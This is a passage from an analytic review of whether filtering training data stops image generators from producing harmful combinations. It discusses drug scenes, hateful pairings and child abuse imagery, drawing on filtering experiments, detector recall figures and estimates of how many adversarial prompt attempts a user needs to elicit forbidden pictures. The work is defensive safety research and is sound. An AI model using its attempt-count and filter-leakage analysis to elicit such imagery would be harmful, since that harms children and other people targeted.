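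Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, studied scenes with several objects and removed far more combinations. They arranged pairs of properties in ten-by-ten grids and withheld between none and 80% of the combinations, with training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 pictures. The more they withheld, the worse the generator drew the missing combinations. Larger training sets helped but didn't remove the problem. The colours of two objects were affected least, the number of objects more, and their relative position most. With half of the combinations missing, wrong colours were usually close to the right ones and wrong counts were off by about one, but wrong positions were widely scattered.

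They repeated the test with ten kinds of realistic objects, two per scene. When a pair had never appeared together in training, the generator often left out one of the objects or drew it wrong. This is the best evidence that removing combinations from training can make a generator draw them less often or less well. However, the effect was strong when large parts of the grid were missing, and a developer who deletes pictures of one harmful pair would remove only a small part.

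Both studies used small networks and artificial scenes, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural images. Janus-Pro, a large model, drew both concepts for 74% of the harmful prompts in TwoHamsters but for only 17.8% of 500 harmless ones, while the other nine text-only generators did better on the harmless prompts. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suspect that the harmless combinations were rare in Janus-Pro's training data. If so, a large generator can have trouble drawing rare combinations, which would suggest that filtering could work. But this is a guess about one model, and they didn't examine its training data.

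A generator that fails to draw a combination when prompted may still contain what it needs to draw it. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coloured digits and photos of faces, giving trained generators a single example of a withheld combination. The method found related patterns in the generator's predictions and combined them, and it drew the missing combination better than simpler methods did. A missing combination is therefore rather weak protection for open-weight models.

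The argument that filtering is fundamentally inadequate contains three separate claims, and the experiments bear mainly on one of them.

### The parts are legitimate

A developer who inspects pictures one at a time will keep both a syringe in a clinic and flour in a bakery, because each is harmless on its own, but the generator can learn to depict drug use from them. The experiments support this fairly well for pairs of common objects that only need to appear together. Deleting pictures of drug use is still sensible, but the generator can learn to depict it without them.

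Filtering may still make the harmful picture less frequent or less convincing, and any reduction helps a closed service that also checks its pictures. If filtering is the only protection, though, the reduction has to be enormous. Keeping a user's chance of success below 10% over twenty attempts requires each attempt to succeed less than about 0.5% of the time. The experiments give no evidence that deleting a single pair of common objects achieves this.

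Some harms do depend on the generator having seen examples. Sethi and colleagues found that generators recombine known values much better than they invent new ones. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, a generator could draw circles with radii only up to about four pixels above that range and two below it. After training on two to seven objects, it drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. More training pictures didn't help in either case. By analogy, a generator that has never seen a naked body probably can't assemble a realistic one out of clothed people. Nudity that is unacceptable by itself falls outside the definition of compositional risk, but it can be one part of a worse combination, and a developer can then remove that part from the training data.

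The most serious reply is that a developer can judge the collection as a whole instead of each picture separately. Component filtering, as in Thorn's advice on pictures of children, removes individually harmless pictures because of what the generator would learn from the whole collection.

Component filtering may not have to be perfect. In the experiments by Okawa and colleagues, the generator learned to change colour after about ten pictures of a large blue circle, but it learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They suggest that a developer might only need to keep a concept below its threshold. But ten pictures is not many, the thresholds differed between concepts even in this simple setting, and nobody can infer from these results how many pictures of syringes a generator with billions of training images would need to learn the concept.

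### There are too many combinations to list

N concepts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 concepts form 49,995,000 pairs. A reviewer who judged one pair per second, working nonstop, would need about nineteen months. The same concepts form about 167 billion sets of three. Zhang, Liang and colleagues call the space of combinations "open-ended" and say their own 51 pairs are only a baseline.

A large company could probably afford to have a language model judge all 50 million pairs. Most pairs are innocent or meaningless, and harmful ones cluster in themes such as underage drinking. People also don't have to do the searching. To find candidates for TwoHamsters, researchers had a language model adopt personas that varied in occupation, faith, race, age and gender, and experts then picked from its proposals. The harder problem is that a pair alone doesn't show whether an image is harmful, since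 a syringe and white powder can also appear together in a pharmacy.

More importantly, this claim applies only to filtering that uses a list, and not all filtering does. A classifier that looks at a whole training picture can recognise drug use without anyone listing "syringe and white powder". A separate objection to the classifier is that the generator can recreate what it deletes. Component filtering even benefits from the number of possible combinations, because removing one concept out of 10,000 eliminates 9,999 pairs at once, including those that nobody thought of. Nearly all of these pairs will be harmless, so the method also removes harmless pictures.

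The claim does count against methods that edit a trained model from a list. Someone has to specify which combinations to erase, and an edit for one pair protects against another only if its effect happens to extend to that pair. The number of combinations is therefore no reason to prefer such edits over filtering. Logic-oriented alignment would avoid this problem only if the generator could recognise harmful combinations that nobody had listed.

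### Meanings change

One of the TwoHamsters pairs is a Chinese person and a bat. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, few people would have seen an insult in a picture of the two together, so a developer cleaning a training set in 2018 would have had no reason to remove it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues argue that a new meme or event can make a previously safe combination harmful. Meanings also differ between places, so a worldwide product can't use a single list of harmful combinations.

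This argument is most convincing for hate speech and harassment, which account for 17 of the 51 pairs, because such pictures often insult people through a shared reference. It is weaker for pictures of self-harm or of children drinking, which are unlikely to become acceptable in the next few years, so a developer can plan for them before training.

An edit based on a list goes out of date, just as a filtered training set does, but updating it usually takes far less work. A filter that acts before training can only account for a new meaning if the developer retrains the generator, whereas an edit changes the finished model. This gives model-internal methods a real advantage for a company that runs its own service. Most of that advantage disappears for an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep the old version. A content filter is even easier to update,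 because the developer can replace it without changing the generator.

### Which kinds of filtering survive

| Claim | Removing harmful images | Component filtering | Content filter | Editing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts are legitimate | Fails for common parts | Works if the part is dispensable | Can judge the whole picture | Can target the combination |
| Too many combinations to list | Needs no list | One removal covers thousands of pairs | Fails if it relies on a blocklist | Fails for unlisted combinations |
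| Meanings change | Needs new training | Needs new training if another part becomes dangerous | Easiest to update | Needs a new edit |

"Fundamentally inadequate" therefore fairly describes deleting harmful pictures and expecting harmful combinations of ordinary objects to disappear as well. The legitimacy of the parts is enough to establish that, and the other two claims add little. None of the three claims rules out component filtering for dangers that a developer can foresee, though its main limitation is the loss of the component.

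## Remove harmful images from the training data

Deleting harmful pictures may make harmful combinations rarer, even if it can't rule them out. Companies have filtered their training sets for years without publishing how much it helps. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment is apparently the first to measure the effect under controlled conditions, though it measured unsafe images in general, not harmful combinations in particular.

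### How a developer cleans a training set

Filtering starts with a policy, a written description of the images to remove. Creţu and colleagues formalize this by writing D for the training set and C for the set of all concepts that its images show. The developer picks a subset of these concepts, C′, and deletes every image in D that shows any of them. In the syringe example, C′ would contain drug use, and component filtering would add syringes.

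A classifier then scores each image for how likely it is to break the policy, and the developer deletes every image above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful images the filter catches, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. Because harmful images are rare, even a good classifier deletes mostly harmless ones. Suppose 12,000 of a million images are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It deletes 11,400 harmful images and 49,400 harmless ones, so about four in five deleted images are harmless. The contamination rate, the share of harmful images in the training set, falls from 1.2% to about 0.06%.

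Finally, the developer trains the generator from scratch on the remaining data, uses it to generate images from a fixed set of prompts, and counts how many of the images are harmful.

Labelling also takes computing time. Friedrich and colleagues needed about 370 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) to label 7.94 million images. At that rate, a billion images would take about 47,000 GPU-hours.

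### What the early filters removed

OpenAI filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and describes the procedure in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Staff collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, trained a classifier and improved it in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images that the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, picked out the harmful examples that these versions tended to get wrong, and searched the unlabelled data for similar images.

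OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall, because a developer can teach a model new things later but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filter removed about 5% of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content, although OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy showed more men than women, and the filtered copy showed almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifier was also biased.

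The company corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. If the classifier gave a probability of P that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the image received a weight of P/(1 − P), so an image with P = 0.8 counted four times. With these weights, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency.

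Stability AI had similar trouble with Stable Diffusion 2 later that year. It filtered the training images with a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, which the company considered conservative. A cut-off that low removes many images that are probably harmless. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1. The model card *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* gives the cut-off for its further training as 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

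*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared version 2.1 with version 1.5, whose training data had no such filter. It reports that version 2.1 produced less sexual imagery when a prompt contained explicit words, but that sexual content still appeared when prompts contained words related to art. This is weak evidence about filtering, because version 2 also had a new text encoder and the last part of 2.1's training used the looser cut-off.

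OpenAI also loosened its filters for DALL·E 3, relaxing the broad ones for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for sub-categories such as hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. Filters with other purposes can also change who appears in the training data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of the filters for a large public image collection, found that a quality filter more often excluded data linked to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. The collection's filter for sexual content let explicit images through.

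Large developers still filter their training data. Black Forest Labs, for example, removes several categories of nude and pornographic images, along with known child abuse material. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) cites compositional risk as one reason, since users might otherwise combine lawful features "into an unlawful composite image".

Developers disclose little about how well such filters work. Black Forest Labs trained its FLUX 3 model on more than a billion images. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes them as "safety-filtered" but doesn't give the filter's threshold or the share of images removed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions filtering pornographic and violent content "on a case-by-case basis" but gives no further detail.

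### Seven training sets for one generator

Friedrich and colleagues avoided this secrecy by training their own models. They changed only the training set, keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter backbone, the settings and the number of training steps the same. They used 7.94 million synthetic images made with FLUX and Midjourney. The LlavaGuard classifier sorted the images by nine categories of harm and labelled 96,000 (1.2%) unsafe.

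They built seven training sets from this collection. They had no more unsafe images for the two large sets with higher contamination, so they repeated the existing ones, adding equal numbers from each category.

| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million (cleaned) | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
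| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Each model drew 10,000 pictures, 1,000 for safe prompts and 9,000 for adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers then classified the results. The measured rates of unsafe pictures differed a lot between classifiers, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the cleaned model. But with all four, the rate was lowest for the cleaned model, higher for the original and higher still for the model with 5% contamination.

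The design separates the proportion of unsafe images from their number, which usually rise together in an ordinary collection. Two of the training sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, one in a total of 7.94 million images and the other in a total of one million. The output was unsafe 20.6% of the time with the larger set and 26.2% with the smaller one, so the number of unsafe images can't explain the difference. With the proportion held at 1.2%, the larger set had eight times as many unsafe images as a set of one million, but the results did not differ significantly. The set of 100,000 did worse, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety.

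However, training on the smaller set also repeated each unsafe image about eight times as often. Every training run used 25.6 million images, counting repeats, which is about three passes through the large set and 26 through the set of a million. To check whether repetition was the real cause, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at a contamination rate of 0.6% for twice as long. Its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the proportion of unsafe images at the usual training length added 1.6 percentage points. They ran this check only once and the differences are small, but the rate of unsafe output stayed flat throughout the extra training, which supports their view that repetition was not the cause.

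A developer therefore needs to remove the same share of unsafe images from a larger collection as from a smaller one. Adding clean images also helps, because it dilutes the unsafe ones.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the seven results, with p and the unsafe output q both in per cent:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve rises steeply, reaching half its full rise at a contamination rate of 1.2%, and then levels off near 27%. Reducing contamination from 9.6% to 5% gains less than one percentage point, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few per cent. But the filter need not be perfect. According to the curve, catching nine tenths of the unsafe images in the original set would bring nearly nine tenths of the benefit of catching them all. The curve is only a rough guide, because it has four adjustable numbers and is based on seven data points.

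### How much cleaning gains

With safe prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of pictures were unsafe whatever the training set, and these few may well be errors by the classifier. The whole benefit of cleaning appears with the adversarial prompts:

| Training set before cleaning | Unsafe output before | Unsafe output after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% contamination | 28.2% | 18.3% | 35% |
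| 1.2% contamination (original) | 22.8% | 18.3% | 20% |

The smaller reduction is probably the better guide to practice, although Friedrich and colleagues emphasise the larger one. They created the 5% set by repeating unsafe images, whereas LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the original collection. It flagged 0.94% of the 1.5 million real web photographs that they labelled later. A developer with a similar collection should expect cleaning to prevent about one in five unsafe pictures. The benefit may be larger if the policy is stricter or the images come from a worse part of the web.

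The size of the effect is also uncertain because training involves chance. The researchers trained five models on the cleaned set and five on the original set, each with a different random seed, and generated images from each model with five more seeds. The models trained on the cleaned set averaged 17.7% unsafe output, and those trained on the original set averaged 21.8%. Single measurements of the cleaned models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. In both published grids of results, one row and one column contain the same five figures, which may be a copying error. All five cleaned models had lower averages than all five original ones, so cleaning almost certainly helps, but a difference of two or three percentage points between single runs could be due to chance.

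A reduction of one fifth gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The researchers gave the cleaned model 256 prompts from the test set and generated 16 pictures for each. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but about 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 93% of them would have done so. The actual share was lower because the unsafe pictures were concentrated in fewer prompts, including 2% whose pictures were all unsafe.

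Cleaning the training data did not measurably reduce picture quality. FID, a score for how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better), was 28.1 for the cleaned model and 27.9 for the original. Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts were also almost identical, and a score that predicts human preference was very slightly worse after cleaning. These are averages over 30,000 ordinary captions, so they would be unlikely to reveal a side effect like the shortage of women that OpenAI found. The filter also removed only 1.2% of the images, far less than the most cautious commercial filters remove.

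### Which kinds of harm respond

The overall figures hide large differences between categories. Here are six of the nine, with unsafe output as a share of all generated pictures:

| Category | Share of unsafe images in the original set | Output after cleaning | Output from the original set | Output at 9.6% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
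| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Cleaning the original set reduced nudity by 40%, sexual content by 25% and violence by 9%, but did not reduce hate or self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues' explanation is that a model must have learned what a naked body looks like to draw one, whereas a hateful picture often consists of ordinary things whose meaning depends on context. They recommend strict filtering for nudity and similar content, and other measures for hate and self-harm.

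The explanation fits what is known about harmful combinations, but part of the result has a simpler one. Only about 200 of the 96,000 unsafe images showed self-harm, and removing 200 images out of nearly eight million could hardly change anything. Even the most contaminated set contained only these same images, each repeated several hundred times. Hateful output did double between the cleaned set and the most contaminated one, though from a very low level. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering would help with a collection that had many different hateful pictures.

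If the researchers are right, filtering helps least with hate, the largest category in TwoHamsters. The syringe beside white powder would belong to "weapons or substance abuse", which fell by 22% after filtering. That category includes both guns and drugs, so the figure doesn't show whether drug scenes became rarer.

Across 17 open-weight generators released between late 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers have filtered nudity but mostly not the other categories. They also note that better models may produce more convincing harmful pictures, which classifiers flag more often.

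### What remains after cleaning

The remaining 16.6% matters most for compositional risk. Friedrich and colleagues attribute it to composition by the backbone because they ruled out other causes.

LlavaGuard may have missed many unsafe images, so the researchers deleted every image that any of their four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the set, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They also argue that LlavaGuard missed far too few images to explain the result, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged just 1.0% of the first cleaned set. Their own results weaken this argument, because they show that a contamination rate of 1.2% adds about four percentage points to unsafe output. The stricter filter is better evidence, since it removed those images too and most of the unsafe output remained. The benefit of the stricter filter itself is hard to measure. In a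 comparison of two sets of 769,000 images, it lowered unsafe output by only 1.5 points, from 15.3% to 13.8%.

The problem is evidently not limited to synthetic training images, which might have passed on tendencies from the generators that made them. After training on about 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had labelled safe, the model's unsafe output was higher than with the synthetic images, at 23.1%. The reason for the increase is unclear because the real photographs also had different sources and captions.

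The size of the backbone also made little difference. With 3.6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion, 16.3% of the output was unsafe after cleaning. A safety-aligned text encoder reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it. All these models shared one basic design, so other designs might behave differently.

The researchers settle on composition by ruling out other explanations, but they don't fully rule out badly drawn pictures. A quarter of the way through training, 33.5% of the cleaned model's pictures counted as unsafe, and by the end only 15.6% did, on a smaller sample of prompts. If the unsafe pictures came from skill at combining concepts, one would expect the share to rise as the model improved. The researchers mention elsewhere that visual artefacts can trigger the classifier. The low rate for safe prompts shows that the classifier seldom flags an ordinary scene by mistake, but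 it may still misjudge a distorted body in a violent scene.

"Composition" also has a broader meaning here than in the definition of compositional risk. The researchers examined 609 prompts that led the cleaned model to produce unsafe pictures. Of these, 154 were in the nudity category and 129 in the violence category. Many of those presumably asked for something unacceptable by itself, not a harmful pairing of harmless concepts. The model may have learned most of what it needed from swimwear, statues and film stills that every classifier rated safe. Making such a picture means extending familiar material slightly, which is a different ability from combining unrelated objects.

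None of the figures apply to illegal material. Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully train or test on it, and they warn against using their results as evidence about any model's ability to produce it.

### What a direct test would need

Creţu and colleagues observe that developers have mostly filtered by rule of thumb, without a formal statement of the problem, and that this makes failures hard to understand. Their notation helps to describe the experiment that is missing. It would start from a collection that contains syringes, white powder and some pictures of the two together, and train the same generator on three versions of it:

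| Version | Concepts removed (C′) | What its result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | How often the model draws the combination after training on examples of it |
| Combination removed | Syringes together with white powder | Whether the separate parts are enough |
| Component removed | All syringes | Whether removing one part prevents the combination |

Random deletions would have to make the three versions the same size, so that they differed only in content. The test prompts would ask for the syringe and the powder together and for each alone, to distinguish a safe model from one that draws poorly. If the second model drew the combination as often as the first, removing harmful pictures would be useless against this pair. If it drew the combination much less often, the claim that a model can make harmful pictures from harmless parts would need qualifying, at least for this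 pair.

A single pair could be unusual, so the experiment should include several, some common and some rare. It also needs several training runs per version, because Friedrich and colleagues' results varied so much between single runs. For most of this, a harmless pair such as a teapot and the moon would work as well as a dangerous one, because the experiment tests whether the model can combine the two. Using harmless pairs would also avoid arguments about which pictures count as harmful.

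The computing is affordable. Friedrich and colleagues used about 2,600 GPU-hours for their first 21 training runs, or roughly 120 per run, so five runs for each version would take about 1,800 GPU-hours for one pair. Labelling is harder, since a few dozen overlooked pictures of the combination might be enough to teach the model that combination. For the second version, the researchers would need a classifier that finds nearly every syringe and heap of powder in millions of images, including small ones in the background.

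## Remove one part of a dangerous combination from the training data

About one in six pictures from Friedrich and colleagues' cleaned model was still unsafe, apparently because the model had put safe parts together. Component filtering targets the parts. If a picture is harmful only when it shows both A and B, then for any prompt

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

where P is the chance that the picture shows them. A generator that never draws a syringe can't draw one beside white powder, however good it is at combining things. The developer needs to remove only one of the two and can choose the one people will miss least.

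The inequality promises little if the filter is leaky, though, because P(A) then stays well above zero.

### Why child-safety organisations want two kinds of picture kept apart

Thorn's guidelines advise developers of open models to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, since a model that has learned both may combine them. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, give the same reason. They add that developers don't practise this kind of curation across the whole industry, although several large companies have pledged to follow the guidelines. (Portnoff works at Thorn but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.)

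The guidelines also suggest a way to estimate the risk without producing anything illegal. A developer can test separately whether the model generates adult sexual content and whether it generates realistic children. If it does both readily and is generally good at combining concepts, Thorn considers it more likely to be able to generate abuse imagery. Thorn notes that this is still an open research question.

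A developer can satisfy the recommendation by removing either part. Creţu and colleagues chose to study removing children from the data because "child" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. For most products, though, adult sexual content is easier to give up. Thorn acknowledges in its guidelines that cleaning a training set too thoroughly can reduce a model's other abilities.

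### A generator that never learned people

In the most drastic version, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI filtered pictures of people out of the training data for a small generator (*GLIDE*, 2021). They labelled several thousand pictures, trained a classifier on them, and set its threshold to miss less than 1% of pictures with people. In a fresh batch of 1,024 pictures, they found no people among those the classifier passed. Together with filters for violent objects and hate symbols, this filter left about 67 million of several hundred million training pictures.

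The filtering worked, at least against someone who only types prompts. The researchers tried a set of adversarial prompts and never got a recognisable human. But the protection depended on training the whole system on filtered data. When they paired the generator with a second network trained on unfiltered pictures, some recognisable facial expressions came back.

They trained another generator of the same size on the full collection to see how much the filtering had hurt performance. It was much better at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered generator was also worse at drawing an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, although none of the filters had targeted these. *GLIDE* attributes this to the smaller training set. If that is right, a company with more pictures could recover some of the lost ability, but few customers would buy a generator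 that draws no people.

### How many children a filter misses

Most developers would need a finer filter, and it is much harder to tell a child from an adult than a person from a landscape. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They took 10,000 web pictures containing people, and two of the researchers labelled each one by hand. They counted anyone who looked under 18 as a child, including in drawings, statues and pictures that show only part of a body. The two labellers disagreed about only 63 pictures, and 16.9% of the rest showed a child.

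The best detector tested found 75.3% of the images containing children. Captions often didn't indicate that a child was present, for example when they mentioned only athletes at a stadium. Software that estimates age from faces failed when the face was hidden or turned away.

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors on this set and on 2,000 labelled pictures from LAION-Face, a large collection of web pictures with faces. These are the detectors with the highest recall of each type:

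| What the detector uses | Children found (Kireev set) | Others wrongly flagged | Children found (LAION-Face) | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The detector that found 93.9% asks an AI model about the picture and also searches the caption for words related to children. Many of its false alarms come from the caption search, which matches these words even inside longer ones, so "celebration" is flagged because it contains "brat". In a close variant of this detector, matching only whole words halved the false alarms and lowered recall by about two percentage points.

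A miss rate of 6.1% sounds small, but the collections are large. The Kireev set is a sample from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of which Creţu and colleagues could download 2,267,817 pictures. About 41.9% of those contain people, and 16.9% of the pictures with people show children. The number of child pictures left after filtering is therefore about

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800.

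The filter deleted 27.2% of the collection, or about 617,000 pictures. By the same estimates, only about 151,000 of these showed a child, so roughly three in four deletions were unnecessary. Pictures showing a child fell from about 7% of the collection to 0.6%.

The most effective detector relied on paid online services and would have been too expensive to run on the 34.3 million pictures in LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues therefore used the same detector as before, which took nine days on eight graphics processors. It found only 87.3% of the children in the collection and left about 519,000 pictures of them. In a collection of billions of pictures, even the most effective detector would miss millions of children.

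### How many attempts a user needs

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch on the full and the filtered version of each collection. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise the same to isolate the effect of filtering. Since nobody can lawfully run such a test on abuse imagery, they asked the generators for the harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filter is meant to remove children, and the glasses represent the part of the combination that stays in the data.

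The study recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures, and at least three of them rated each one. They used a seven-point scale to rate how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

With r as the share of successes, the study turns the formula for repeated attempts into a measure of difficulty. This is the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives a user a probability of at least α of getting one such picture:

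1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r). The study sets α at 0.95, which leads to these values:

| Success rate per attempt (r) | Attempts needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A filter that halves the success rate from 50% to 25% forces the user to make only six more attempts. For low rates, n is roughly 3/r, so the rate has to fall by a factor of a thousand to make misuse a thousand times slower. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose how long the attempts should take, such as 20 years. If one picture takes ten seconds, 20 years allow about 63 million attempts, and r would have to be below about one in 20 million.

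The filtered generators fell far short of this. A user needed 12 attempts with the generator trained on Conceptual Captions (a success rate of about 23%) and 9 with the one trained on LAION-Face. A more determined simulated user needed only 9 and 7, respectively. These figures apply only when users are limited to sending prompts. The filter didn't protect open-weight models.

Filtering still had a clear effect, however. The raters' confidence fell by 2.4 points on the seven-point scale for Conceptual Captions and by 2.1 for LAION-Face. The average apparent age of the children in the successful pictures also rose, from 7.6 to 15.0 years for Conceptual Captions and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. Perhaps the detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, so the children left in the training data are mostly teenagers.

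This makes the figure of 12 attempts harder to interpret. Many successes must have shown people close to adulthood, so a test that counted only obvious children would have given a higher figure. But the study and US law both define a child as anyone under 18, so a shift towards older children doesn't solve the problem.

Creţu and colleagues see the lower figure for LAION-Face as confirmation that larger collections weaken the filter. They may be right, but the collections also differ in other ways. The filter missed twice the share of children in LAION-Face, and about 2% of the remaining pictures were of children, compared with 0.6% in Conceptual Captions. Every picture in LAION-Face also contains a face, so the generator trained on it drew people better from the start. The comparison can't show which of these differences made the task easier.

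### What a child wearing glasses can stand for

The experiment depends on the generator's ability to draw a child and its ability to combine the child with something else. The stand-in is good evidence about the first ability, because the filter removed the same concept that it would remove in practice. If about a quarter of the attempts still produce a child with glasses, the generator has evidently not lost the concept of a child.

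It is much weaker evidence about the second ability. Glasses are a small addition to a face, whereas the real harm involves bodies and poses, which may be harder for a generator to draw. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex and that they can't legally check whether their results carry over to it. Some of the children that the filter missed may also have been wearing glasses, in which case the generator had seen the combination itself. Developers who remove abuse material from the training data are trying to prevent this. For both reasons, the real number of attempts could be higher than 12.

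The number of attempts could also be lower. The study's generators learned from a few million or a few tens of millions of low-resolution pictures, far fewer than commercial models, and stronger generators are usually better at combining concepts. The stand-in also always shows a face, so it can't cover pictures without one. These weaknesses of the stand-in affect both filtered and unfiltered generators, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the number of attempts. Developers shouldn't treat 12 as an estimate for any real product.

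A more complex harmless stand-in would help, perhaps a specific pose or two people interacting. Creţu and colleagues point out that this might require larger training sets, because testing the filter only makes sense if a generator trained on unfiltered data can draw the combination.

### What disappears along with the children

Pictures of children also show other things, so a generator trained without these pictures loses some of those things too. Creţu and colleagues had each generator draw 50 pictures of each of three concepts related to children: playgrounds, mothers and women.

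After filtering, the LAION-Face generator often failed to draw a playground, and raters' confidence that its images showed one fell by 2.3 points. The Conceptual Captions generator showed no significant loss. The researchers suspect that enough empty playgrounds remained in its training data, because more than half of the pictures in that collection have no people in them. Every picture in LAION-Face has a face, and the faces on a playground are mostly children's.

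Filtering Conceptual Captions made mothers easier to draw, probably because fewer of the remaining pictures included children. Mothers also looked 12.5 years older after this filtering, and 8.8 years older after filtering LAION-Face. Women were still recognisable with both datasets, but the generator trained on filtered LAION-Face more often drew them as paintings or in other artistic styles.

Some of this damage could come from the many harmless pictures the filter deleted by mistake, so the researchers trained two more generators using filters with far fewer false alarms. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings, but playgrounds were still hard to draw. With Conceptual Captions, new problems appeared, including fewer playgrounds. A more precise filter therefore helps with some side effects, but others seem to come from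 the absence of children in the training data.

A standard quality score, which compares generated pictures with real ones across thousands of captions, would not have revealed most of this. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. A developer who removes syringes should likewise test generated pictures of nurses, clinics and vaccination posters separately. Larger collections would probably still contain enough pictures of playgrounds after filtering for the generator to learn them, but Creţu and colleagues expect the change in how mothers look to remain, because the filter removes some kinds of pictures of mothers more often than others.

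### What better detectors would change

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, give a rough idea of how few pictures of a subject a filter must leave to limit imitation. They counted how often hundreds of celebrities, politicians and artists appeared in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models, and measured how closely the models could imitate each. Imitation improved noticeably at somewhere between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and the subject.

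If the same threshold applied to children, a filter for Conceptual Captions could leave at most 600 of about 161,000 child pictures, which requires a recall of at least 99.6%. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of which show children, the filter could miss only about one in 230,000 of the child pictures. No existing detector comes close to that rate, and human reviewers probably couldn't achieve it either.

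But the threshold is for one person's face or one artist's style, and it may not apply to "child", a broad category that a generator could learn from many different pictures. The number of pictures may also matter less than their share, as Friedrich and colleagues found for unsafe images in general. The generator trained without people also suggests this. A check of about a thousand pictures can't rule out that 0.3% of the remaining ones, or about 200,000, showed people, yet the generator drew no recognisable humans. However, it was a small and fairly weak model. If the share matters more, a filter with about 99% recall might already make a large difference, which could be tested with a harmless concept at moderate cost.

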